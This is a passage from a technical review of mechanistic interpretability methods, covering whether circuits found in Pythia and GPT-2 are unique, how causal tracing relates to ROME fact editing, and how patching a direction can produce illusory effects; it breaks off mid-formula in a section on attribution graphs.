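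The evaluation metrics may explain why such weak circuits remained in the analysis. Comprehensiveness, which measures how much removing a circuit harms the behaviour, rejected only 0.3% of the protocols that used it. Sufficiency, which measures how well the circuit performs alone, rejected 77.9%, KL divergence 63.0%, and the logit difference 67.9%. As a result, comprehensiveness accounted for 52% of the surviving protocols instead of the planned 25%, and a circuit can pass that test without being able to perform the task.

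Mahale reports these imbalances, including that 52% of all protocols were discarded. The figures come from one author's work on one small model and one task. Crossing every option also produces combinations that researchers may never have used. The library lacks optimal ablation, so the grid omits at least one defensible choice. Mahale registered a smaller replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it when the paper appeared in August 2026.

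## Different circuits for the same copying task in Pythia models

Mahale's circuits came from thousands of different protocols, and their results on individual prompts matched hardly more often than chance. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, kept the protocol fixed and changed only how common the words in the prompts were. Their circuits also differed in many edges, but a circuit found with rare words usually worked on common words too, and vice versa.

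### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Each prompt consists of five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. The model should continue with the target, which followed the same five words earlier. In the corrupted prompt, other random words replace the second copy of the five, so nothing indicates which word to copy.

Bayat Makou and colleagues counted how often each word occurs in the Pile, the public text collection used to train Pythia models. They grouped words into four frequency bands, each spanning a factor of about 3.5, and matched the bands for word length. A control condition mixed words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. For each of the five conditions, they drew three sets of prompts and ran ACDC, the search that removes edges one at a time, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Finding the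 resulting 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours.

The four larger models copy the right word at least 92.9% of the time. Their circuits keep at least 80% of that accuracy, and ablating a circuit's edges removes almost all of it. The smallest model is right only 30% to 67% of the time, depending on the band, so its results are harder to interpret. Overlap in the table is the Jaccard index, and all figures are averages.

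| Model | Edges kept | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 30.9% | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Pythia-160M | 12.3% | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-410M | 4.4% | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Pythia-1B | 9.1% | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.8% | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

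In the largest model, two circuits from different word-frequency bands share about half their edges, and two from the same band share only slightly more. This gap is statistically reliable in all five models, so word frequency does affect which edges ACDC keeps, but drawing new prompts from the same band changes the circuit far more than word frequency does. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21% to 27% of edges recurred in all three circuits from a band.

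### Testing whether the differences matter

A researcher who compared only the edges might conclude that the model has separate mechanisms for rare and common words. To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues took the edges that appear in all five conditions, which they call the universal core, and measured how much accuracy a circuit's other edges add:

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the circuit's own condition}}$$

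In Pythia-1.4B, the core alone was correct about 12% of the time. The additional edges raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own condition and 73.3 points on the others, for a transfer efficiency of 0.97. Transfer efficiency in the other models ranged from 0.81 to 0.96. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

This test probably added all of a circuit's edges outside the core, although Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the added edges as those found in only one condition. In every model, the gains equal the whole gap between the core and the full circuit, yet the paper reports elsewhere that single-condition edges close almost none of that gap. If the test did add all the edges outside the core, it shows that whole circuits transfer between conditions, but doesn't isolate the edges that look specialized.

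Circuits also kept an advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points on their own condition. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to resample ablation, because the advantage vanished under zero ablation. But in the three largest models, the added edges gained at most 0.4 points under zero ablation, which left little effect to compare. With mean ablation, the advantage in those models rose to about 5 to 7 points, though it was not statistically significant. A small amount of real specialization remains possible.

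The strongest evidence for a common mechanism comes from a looser definition of the core. Edges that appear in at least three of the five conditions recover at least 99% of the full circuit's performance in every model above 70 million parameters. Random variation in the search could explain why this larger core works when the strict one fails. If a useful edge has a 90% chance of appearing in any one circuit, it has only a 59% chance of appearing in all five, but a 99% chance of appearing in at least three.

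The edges outside the strict core also look borderline. When Bayat Makou and colleagues ranked edges by EAP-IG score, edges found in only one condition typically ranked at or below the cutoff for a circuit of the same size, while core edges ranked well above it. The core contains most of the previous-token and induction heads, which together copy repeated text.

The averages hide a difference between the two directions of transfer. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the more common words, but circuits from the more common bands scored only 71.7% on the rarer words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to circuit size, because rarer words led to larger circuits that contain much of what the smaller ones use. In a second experiment, on subject-verb agreement, rarer nouns did not consistently lead to larger circuits, and the asymmetry reversed in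 four of the five models. Circuits again transferred well, and the edges found in at least three conditions recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy.

### A control with two real mechanisms

High transfer would mean little if the tests could not detect different mechanisms, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a task that requires two. The first token of each prompt is one of two cues. After one cue, the model must find an earlier copy of the last word and give the word that followed it. After the other, it must ignore the rest of the prompt and use a fixed table of word pairs memorized in training.

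They trained ten small transformers, seven of which learned both rules. Six models passed a check done before the search for circuits: ablating the attention heads after the first layer had to impair copying but not the memorized rule, and ablating the MLP blocks there had to do the opposite.

In those six, circuits for the same rule had an average overlap of 0.789 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.211, compared with 0.141 expected from their sizes alone. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.06, so the edges specific to one rule did not help with the other.

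The tests can therefore detect two mechanisms in separate parts of a small network, but they might miss two that use the same heads in different ways. ACDC also kept or removed each edge at all token positions at once, so a circuit could transfer between two bands even if they used the same edge at different positions.

### Keeping all of a component's outgoing edges

ACDC selects edges, but researchers often test the result by keeping whole components intact, as Wang and colleagues did. With this test, if a head sends its output to 50 later components and the circuit includes only one of those edges, the circuit's score also includes the effect of the other 49.

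Bayat Makou and colleagues measured this effect on the universal core. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy was 12% when they kept only the core's edges, and about 97% when they kept every outgoing edge of the components where those edges start. This 85-point difference was the largest among the five models, and the smallest was 22 points. The core contains 48% to 91% of the circuits' components, depending on the model, but in Pythia-1.4B it contains only about 27% of their edges. Component-level scoring, which keeps all the outgoing edges, restored many of the missing ones.

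The 85 points apply to a deliberately incomplete circuit. The full circuits in the same model already average 88% when scored by edges, so scoring whole components could raise that average by at most 12 points. It can also lower a score, as Miller and colleagues found when they kept the extra edges in the indirect-object circuit. Either way, researchers who report a list of edges but score whole components are testing a larger circuit than the one they report.

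### Why Mahale found disagreement

Bayat Makou and colleagues used one search method, one kind of ablation and one threshold per model. Mahale varied all of these, and a third of his circuits had only ten edges and performed about as well as guessing. Changing the search method would have produced weak circuits in the Pythia models too. In the four larger models, EAP-IG's circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of accuracy, while ACDC's circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%.

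The two studies also measured agreement differently. Mahale corrected for chance, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues report that, in the four larger models, two circuits agreed 78% to 93% of the time on whether a prompt was easy enough to answer correctly. Accurate circuits often agree even if their errors are unrelated. Average accuracy in these models ranged from 88% to 96%, and two circuits would both be right or both be wrong by chance on 79% of prompts at the lower accuracy and 92% at the higher. The observed agreement may therefore be little better than chance.

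The results may therefore conflict less than they seem to. The Pythia circuits are equally accurate on average, but they may fail on different prompts.

### Testing what a component computes

Neither kind of score shows what a component computes. Suppose a network adds three numbers, $a + b + c$, and patching shows that a group of neurons affects the answer. The neurons might hold $a + b$, or they might hold only $a$ while $b$ reaches the output another way. Replacing their activations changes the answer in both cases.

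An interchange intervention, which is activation patching with a prediction about the exact result, can distinguish these hypotheses. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 + 2 + 3 but replaces the neurons' activations with those from 4 + 1 + 5. If the neurons hold $a + b$, they carry 5, and the output should be 5 + 3 = 8. If they hold only $a$, the output should be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of such swaps for which the network gives the predicted answer.

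Causal abstraction extends this idea to a whole algorithm. The researcher proposes an algorithm and a mapping from the network's activations to the values of the algorithm's variables. The explanation holds if changing a variable in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network always lead to matching results.

Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis by swapping in activations that should leave the output unchanged if the hypothesis is true. In the example, the researcher inserts activations from 2 + 1 + 9, where $a + b$ is still 3. If the neurons hold the sum, the output stays at 6, but if they hold only $a$, it becomes 2 + 2 + 3 = 7. The full method makes such swaps throughout the network at once, uses random inputs for the parts that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, and measures how much of the model's performance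 remains. Passing doesn't prove the hypothesis, because the claim that the neurons hold $a$ and $b$ separately would also pass, since swaps that preserve both numbers preserve their sum.

Bayat Makou and colleagues used interchange interventions to compare frequency bands. They replaced the residual stream at the last position with the one from a prompt in another band, then checked whether the model gave the other prompt's target. The four larger models did so at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band.

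This supports a weaker conclusion than the paper draws. The figures come from the layer where the swap worked best, which is late in every model (layer 21 of 24 in Pythia-1.4B). By then the residual stream may already contain the answer, so the test could succeed even if the model had found it in different ways. Bayat Makou and colleagues did find an earlier difference, which they can't explain. When they converted the residual stream to a prediction after each layer, the prediction settled at 78% to 90% of the model's depth for rare words and at 61% to 72% for common words.

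### Several explanations of a small network

More than one explanation can also pass tests of computation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on Boolean functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The networks were small enough to check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each.

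They searched in two directions. Starting from the network, they listed circuits that reproduce its output perfectly, then looked for logic gates that match the neurons in each circuit. Starting from an algorithm, they looked for groups of neurons that match its variables under interchange interventions. They found:

- several circuits with no errors
- several valid interpretations of a single circuit
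- several algorithms with perfect interchange intervention accuracy
- several places in the network that match the same algorithm perfectly

Different algorithms can explain the same outputs. XOR, for example, can be computed as "$x$ or $y$, but not both", or as "$x$ without $y$, or $y$ without $x$". The intermediate steps differ, but the answers are always the same. A neuron's function can also be ambiguous. Suppose its activation is 0.1 when neither input is true, 0.5 when one is, and 0.9 when both are. The neuron computes "or" if the researcher counts values above 0.3 as true, but "and" if the cutoff is 0.7.

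Méloux and colleagues chose candidate explanations that conflict, so the candidates are not descriptions of one mechanism at different levels of detail. The researchers suggest that several explanations could be accepted as long as each one helps to predict or control the network's behaviour. Choosing a single explanation would require stricter criteria or several kinds of evidence. Language models differ from these tiny networks in many ways, but the result shows that a perfect score doesn't guarantee a unique explanation.

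Additional tests can rule out some circuits. In another toy network, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds* found several circuits with perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity. Tests that intervened on the rest of the network identified one set of nodes, but those nodes could be connected in several ways, and every version had the same score.

### Searching for circuits that don't overlap

Repeated searches in the Pythia models produced different circuits by accident, but Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for them deliberately in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. Their method learns which edges to keep while penalizing any edge that an earlier circuit uses. Each circuit must work when everything outside it is set to zero.

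Two circuits found for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, both gave the right name on every prompt. They share 96 edges (an overlap of 4.1%), while two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. Their components overlap more, at 64%, but each circuit uses around 70% of all components, so high overlap is expected. Over 20 runs, the circuits averaged 99.6% accuracy and had only 11 edges in common.

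Chen and colleagues also searched within those shared edges and found a three-edge circuit with 86.7% accuracy. It runs from the input to the first MLP block, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. The head's queries and keys receive nothing from the prompt, so it should attend equally to every position. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover and the subject occurs twice, so the head should lower the subject's logit more than the recipient's. If so, the circuit finds the correct answer by a shortcut, using a head that normally lowers that answer's logit.

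When Chen and colleagues excluded these three edges, their search no longer found a circuit with more than 80% accuracy. They did find accurate circuits when they treated the two name orders as separate tasks, and they conclude that no edge is necessary. But separating the orders makes the task easier, because the answer is always the first name in ABBA sentences and the second in BABA sentences. A circuit can therefore succeed without detecting which name is repeated.

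### The argument from near-equal sums

Chen and colleagues also argue mathematically that different circuits for the same task should exist. Their argument resembles a puzzle about sums, in which there are 184,756 ways to choose 10 numbers from a list of 20. If every number on the list is a whole number from 0 to 100, the total of the 10 chosen numbers can take at most 1,001 values, so many of the choices must have the same total.

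The argument applies this to circuits:

1. Assume that each edge adds a fixed amount to each logit on each prompt. A circuit's effect is then a sum, made up of $D$ numbers, one for every combination of logit and prompt.
2. Divide the range of each number into intervals of width $\delta$. If a circuit has $s$ edges and no edge contributes more than $B$, the number of possible combinations of intervals is at most

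$$K = \left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}$$

3. If there are more than $K$ circuits of $s$ edges, two of them must fall into the same combination. Their effects then differ by at most $\delta$ on every logit.
4. If there are enough circuits in one combination, some pair of them must share few edges.
5. If both circuits' logits are also close to the full model's, and the model prefers its top answer by a wide enough margin, both circuits give that answer.

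The fifth step depends on the circuits being close to the full model, which Chen and colleagues assume but the counting doesn't show. Two circuits can have nearly equal effects and both be far from the full model, in which case they are wrong in the same way. Chen and colleagues also assume that effects add up as they would for small changes, although these circuits remove about 97% of the edges.

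The counting condition is also hard to meet. The proof treats each head or MLP block as one edge, so GPT-2 small has 156 edges and fewer than $10^{47}$ possible circuits. Even if only the logit difference matters and each value falls into one of ten intervals, 47 prompts allow $10^{47}$ combinations, so the argument no longer guarantees a matching pair. A finer graph has many more circuits, so the guarantee would hold for more prompts. The proof shows how non-uniqueness could arise, but the experiments are better evidence that it does.

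### One mechanism or no single circuit

The different circuits may be imperfect samples of a single mechanism. In that case, the model copies text in one way, but several edges can carry the same information, and each search keeps a slightly different set of them. Alternatively, there may be no single circuit, because the model's computation is spread over so many connections that many sparse subgraphs can perform the task. Chen and colleagues favour this second view.

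The Pythia results fit the first reading better, because repeated searches find the same copying heads and the edges found in most conditions account for almost all of the performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues say their evidence supports the conclusion that the searches are unstable and the subgraphs are not unique, but doesn't establish that the model contains several independent pathways.

If a model had two independent mechanisms running side by side, ablating one should leave the other working. The results don't look like that in either Pythia or GPT-2 small. In the Pythia models, ablating any of the 75 circuits reduced accuracy to 0.44% or less. In GPT-2 small, ablating the first of the two low-overlap circuits reduced accuracy to 46%, about the level of guessing between two names, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges were still in place. The second circuit must therefore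 depend on some of the 96 shared edges, or else other parts of the model interfere with it.

The overlap between circuits also depends on how much of the model's behaviour they have to reproduce. Chen and colleagues ran another search method with two targets. The lowest overlap between any two circuits was 0.06 when they only had to choose the right name, and 0.34 when they had to match the full model's probabilities for every token. Some of the variety therefore comes from requiring circuits to reproduce only part of the model's behaviour, but even with the second target the set of edges was far from unique.

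The main heads can thus keep the same roles across many different lists of edges. This seems the most likely explanation for the different copying circuits in Pythia, but it may not hold for tasks where the model has no consistent method. In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) studied addition in Gemma-2-2B, dividing the problems into 64 groups by the number of digits in each operand. He ranked all the edges by importance for each group and compared the rankings instead of selecting a circuit, so the comparison doesn't depend on a cutoff.

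The rankings differed between problems with a longer first number and problems with a longer second number. Accuracy also differed, in some cases by more than 20 percentage points when the two lengths were reversed. A model that used the same method for both should do about equally well on 12,345 + 67 and 67 + 12,345. Because the structural differences accompany a difference in behaviour, it would be a mistake to dismiss them as noise from the search. But this evidence is only a correlation. Running circuits from one group of problems on another would test more directly whether the model adds in two different ways.

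## Facts located by causal tracing and then edited

If a model stores a fact in a particular place, changing the weights there should change the stored fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a form of activation patching to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts such as the Space Needle's location in Seattle. To test the result, they rewrote individual facts by editing weights in that region. The edits worked, which seemed to confirm the localization.

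### Tracing a fact through the network

Causal tracing is denoising with random noise as the corruption. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", it adds noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), so that the model usually loses the answer. It then restores the clean residual stream at one token and layer at a time and measures how much the probability of "Seattle" rises.

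Across 1,000 factual prompts that the model completed correctly, the noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring the residual stream at the last token of the subject, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss. Late layers at the end of the prompt also had large effects, as expected, since the model produces its answer there.

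Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of attention layers and MLP blocks separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs 1.6. The trace therefore points to a range of MLP layers but can't show which of them holds a fact.

In a further test, Meng and colleagues restored the residual stream at this token but held the MLP outputs there at their noisy values. Restoring an early layer then had little effect, while restoring a later layer worked almost as well as before. This suggests that the middle MLP blocks turn information about the subject's identity into something that later layers can use. The team proposed that these blocks recall facts about the subject, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the end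 of the prompt.

### Rewriting the fact

Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes one weight matrix. An MLP block first computes the activations of its neurons, and a second matrix $W$ then converts these into the vector that the block adds to the residual stream. ROME treats $W$ as a memory in which the neuron activations $k$ are a key and the output $Wk$ is the stored value. (These keys have nothing to do with the keys in attention.) An edit takes three steps:

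1. Average the neuron activations at the subject's last token over several short texts, to get the subject's key $k_*$.
2. Use gradient descent to find an output $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer, with a penalty for changing how it continues "The Space Needle is a".
3. Change $W$ so that $k_*$ now produces $v_*$, with as little disturbance as possible to other keys.

The third step has an exact solution:

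$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

The matrix $C$ records which keys are common in ordinary text. If $C$ is the identity matrix, the output for any key $k$ changes by $(v_* - Wk_*)$ times $(k_* \cdot k)/(k_* \cdot k_*)$. The output changes by the full amount for the subject's own key $k_*$ and not at all for a key at a right angle to it.

Meng and colleagues edited false statements into GPT-2 XL, such as "Pierre Curie worked in medicine", and tested 7,500 of them. After editing, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, the true answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also reached 100% on the edited statements, but only 40.4%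 on the similar subjects.

The edits generalized best at the subject's last token and in the middle layers, peaking at layer 18. On average, editing worked best roughly where tracing had found the largest effects. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

### Comparing facts one at a time

Even when the averages agree, tracing a particular fact may not show where to edit it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completes correctly. The usual edits target layers 4 to 9, but tracing placed many of these facts elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

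They edited each fact separately at nine different layers. Their measure of success was how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability the edit achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

They compared this with the tracing effect at the same layer, which is the share of the lost probability recovered by restoring the MLP outputs around that layer. If tracing shows where to edit, facts with a large effect at a layer should be easier to edit there. The correlation was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers.

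A regression gave the same result. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in rewrite scores, and the tracing effect alone explained 1.6%. Together they explained 94.8%.

The 94.7% is less informative than it looks because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had very little variation to explain. The regression errors that Hase and colleagues report imply that edits at the last layer nearly always failed, and this layer alone could account for almost all of the 94.7%. But the lack of variation can't fully explain why tracing added so little, because tracing also added little for rephrased prompts, where success varied more. For those prompts, layer explained 27.9% of the variance in ROME's success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 30.3%.

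Hase and colleagues also changed the goal of the edit to make it more like tracing. The table shows how much of the variance in rewrite scores the layer explains alone, and how much the layer and tracing effect explain together, for ROME and for fine-tuning five neighbouring layers.

| Goal of the edit | ROME, layer | ROME, both | Fine-tuning, layer | Fine-tuning, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the true answer with a false one | 94.7% | 94.8% | 77.5% | 77.7% |
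| Switch to the answer the model gives under noise | 29.4% | 31.0% | 75.1% | 75.2% |
| Make the true answer less likely | 85.7% | 85.8% | 69.8% | 70.0% |
| Make the true answer more likely | 88.0% | 88.0% | 42.4% | 43.6% |
| Get the true answer despite noise on the subject | 42.2% | 42.5% | 63.4% | 66.6% |

The last goal is closest to causal tracing, because it uses the same noisy prompts and the same answer. Even for that goal, tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Hase and colleagues found similar results with another dataset, with GPT-2 XL, and when they located facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them. The results were also similar for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, so the explanation can't simply be that every fact is spread over the whole network.

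### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

Because components add their outputs to the residual stream, a strong enough change in one layer can outweigh the other layers' contributions. Suppose three layers add 1, 4 and 1 to the logit of "Spain", the right answer, and nothing to the logit of "Sweden". The second layer contributes most to "Spain", but an edit that makes any one of the three add 10 to "Sweden" will change the answer.

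Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some of them do. Meng and colleagues had similarly conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could hold any fact. Successful edits across those layers are therefore consistent with their account, but don't show where the fact was stored before the edit. It remains unclear why edits work across such a wide range of layers, since later layers depend on getting the right information from earlier ones.

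Causal tracing measures where restored activations help the model recover a fact, whereas editing tests where new weights can override it, so these results don't show that tracing is uninformative. Tracing also pointed to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. Hase and colleagues tested only short factual prompts and models of up to 6 billion parameters. They also tested only whole layers, so a finer localization might be a better guide to where to edit.

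Many researchers have checked a localization by editing the located part and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. That check is weak if the same edit would have worked elsewhere, so a stronger test also tries the edit at places the localization rules out. Some researchers who only want to change an answer now skip tracing. For example, *CounterMoral* (2026), which edits moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, applies ROME at an editing toolkit's default layer.

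Localization may matter more for removing a fact than for overriding it. In the example with three layers, the contributions to "Spain" remain after the edit, and a different prompt or further training might bring the old answer back. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) uses localization based on mechanisms to make editing and unlearning more robust. Hase and colleagues measured what the model answered right after an edit and did not try to recover the old fact, so their results don't rule out that localization helps with removal. A fair test would make equally strong edits at located and at other components, then compare how well the edits survive rephrasing and retraining.

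### Patching a direction

Both causal tracing and ROME work on whole layers, but a layer's activation can hold many pieces of information at once. Researchers therefore often look for a single direction that carries the one they are interested in. To patch a direction $v$ of length 1 from a source prompt into a base prompt, they change the base activation only along $v$:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}} + \big(v \cdot h_{\text{source}} - v \cdot h_{\text{base}}\big)\,v$$

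Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can produce the expected answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. They illustrate this with a toy network, which Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) reanalyse in *Whose Effect Is It?*. For an input $x$, the network's state is $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second number plus the third.

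The network therefore uses only the third number. The first also depends on the input, but nothing reads it. The output would respond to the second, but that is always 0. Now take a base input of 0, with state $(0, 0, 0)$ and output 0, and a source input of 1, with state $(1, 0, 1)$ and output 1. Patching along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ gives the state

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2}, 0\right)$$

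and the output is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} + 0 = 1$, exactly as if the input had been 1. But the third number, the only one the network uses, hasn't changed. The patch picked up the difference between the inputs from the first number, which is disconnected from the output, and wrote half of it into the second, which is normally dormant. Patching either number alone would have had no effect.

This can happen in many ways in MLP blocks, which usually have several times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so many combinations of neuron activations cancel out and never affect the block's output. Makelov and colleagues found a real case on the indirect-object task, in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the circuit that Wang and colleagues traced. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction that, when patched, makes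 the model give the source prompt's answer. Patching the direction they found lowered the logit difference by 46.7%, but patching the whole layer raised it by 8%, as Tanyel and Ayvaz point out.

This mechanism could also explain the editing results. If $W$ is the block's second matrix, patching along a direction $v$ changes the block's output by a multiple of $Wv$. ROME can make the same change on that prompt with a suitable $v_*$. Makelov and colleagues show that patches along one direction approximately correspond to rank-one edits, so an edit can work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer where the fact isn't stored.

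They found another direction for the same task in the residual stream, where they think this problem is less likely, and confirmed its role with further experiments on the mechanism. They don't conclude that researchers should stop patching directions.

### Whether the effect is an illusion

Makelov and colleagues call the misleading cases interpretability illusions. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that the definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. A test based on that definition could therefore reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They also argue that the illusions found in practice are artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions, though they credit the examples with advancing the field.

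Part of the disagreement is about what a successful patch is evidence for. According to Tanyel and Ayvaz, Wu and colleagues would treat well-supported cases as evidence of causal structure latent in the model. This is reasonable if the question is what the model *could* do when someone changes its state. In the toy network, the second number can control the output, but it would be false to claim that the network uses that number to compute its answer on ordinary inputs.

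### When a part has more effect than the whole

Researchers often treat a larger effect as better evidence that they have found the right direction. Yet directions found by DAS often change the output more than patching the entire activation does, even though the entire activation contains the direction. Tanyel and Ayvaz explain this with the same first-order approximation that underlies attribution patching. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the source and base activations and $w$ the gradient of the output. The effect of patching along a direction $d$ of length 1 is then approximately

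$$e(d) \approx (w \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

The first factor is how strongly the output responds to movement along $d$, and the second is how far the activation moves along $d$. If a set of orthogonal directions spans the whole space, their effects add up to $w \cdot \Delta$, the effect of patching the whole activation. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole activation only if the other directions have a negative combined effect.

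For example, let $\Delta = (1, 0)$ and $w = (1, 1)$. Patching the whole activation has an effect of 1, and so does patching along $(1, 0)$, the direction in which the two prompts differ. Patching along the direction halfway between $\Delta$ and $w$ has an effect of 1.207, and patching at right angles to that direction has an effect of −0.207. The halfway direction's effect exceeds 1 because patching along it also moves the activation by 0.354 along the second coordinate, where the prompts don't differ. With $w = (0, 1)$, patching the whole activation has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction has an effect of ½, which has the form of Makelov and colleagues' illusion.

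A method that rewards larger effects will favour such in-between directions. If $\theta$ is the angle between the change in activation and the direction that the output responds to, the largest possible effect of one direction, relative to the whole, is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

At the last state before the output, the median angle across tasks with two possible answers was 79.7°, which makes the maximum effect about 3.3 times the effect of the whole change. Attribution patching estimates the effect of the whole change, $w \cdot \Delta$, so it isn't inflated in this way.

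### Measuring the excess

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and 14 models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They first patched the last state before the output. Replacing that whole state always has the same effect as replacing the input, so any larger effect must come from the choice of direction. DAS, trained in the usual way to make the source prompt's answer as likely as possible, had a larger effect than replacing the whole state in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. Its median effect ranged across models from 1.64 to 3.00 times that of replacing the whole state.

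They then trained DAS from the same starting directions, but to match the effect of replacing the input rather than to maximize the answer's probability. The median result was now within 3.0% of that effect. The models and prompts were the same, so the excess came from the training objective.

Inside the network, patching the DAS direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole state at 16,489 of the 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence part tested, across six models of up to a billion parameters. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B judges a movie review that contains the word "cherished". Patching the whole state at that word in layer 10 had 9% of the effect of replacing the input, while patching the DAS direction had 86%.

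Attention explains much of the difference. A learned direction can make later heads attend more to the patched word, even when patching the whole state wouldn't. When Tanyel and Ayvaz froze the attention weights, the effect at "cherished" fell from 86% to 9%. Across all the places tested, freezing the weights removed 58% of the excess but only 10% of the effect of patching whole states.

At 4,300 places, DAS changed the output although patching the whole state had no clear positive effect. Most of these changes were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of replacing the input, but a map of DAS results would still mark these places as relevant. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of the whole state at each place, most of the excess effect disappeared, so the result depends strongly on the training target. However, a direction trained to have the right effect isn't necessarily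 the one the model uses.

### Comparing with the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend three steps for anyone who reports the effect of a learned direction:

1. Patch the whole state at the same place, alone and together with one other part of the sentence at the same layer. Take its effect alone or the effect it adds to the other part, whichever is larger.
2. Divide the learned effect by this value. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the choice of direction and don't count it as stronger evidence.
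3. If patching the whole state has no clear positive effect, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the model uses that place.

They also recommend repeating the measurement with frozen attention. The comparison takes at most five patched runs per prompt pair, so there is little reason to leave it out.

Patching a second part of the sentence helps when two places carry the same information, but it can't detect an effect that needs three or more places. If patching the whole state has a weak effect, the information may therefore be redundant, as with the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

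The comparison also measures only the size of an effect, so it can miss a misleading direction. In the toy network, the illusory direction and the whole state both have an effect of exactly 1, so their ratio does not reveal the illusion. Conversely, a direction can have a larger effect than the whole state even when other experiments support it. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated lowered the logit difference by 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole state.

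Edits may have the same problem, since ROME also chooses its new value by the effect that value has on the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz warn that an edit trained to remove a harmful behaviour might suppress it through a route the model doesn't normally use and leave the original route intact. They did not test edits. Doing so would require a reference other than whole-state patching, which shows only what happens when one natural activation replaces another.

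## Attribution graphs and groups of neurons in recent models

A direction that researchers train to change a model's output may act through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Attribution graphs raise a similar doubt about a whole network. Researchers build these graphs by training a large set of features to imitate the model's MLP blocks, then tracing how those features lead to an answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method at Anthropic in *Circuit Tracing* and tried it on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. A companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applies it to a range of Haiku's behaviours. Willison, in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, highlights the paper's finding that Haiku uses similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages.

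### Replacing the MLP blocks with features

The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, a network that learns to reproduce the MLP blocks' outputs while keeping few features active at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. With $x^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^{\ell}$ and the reconstructed MLP output $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ are

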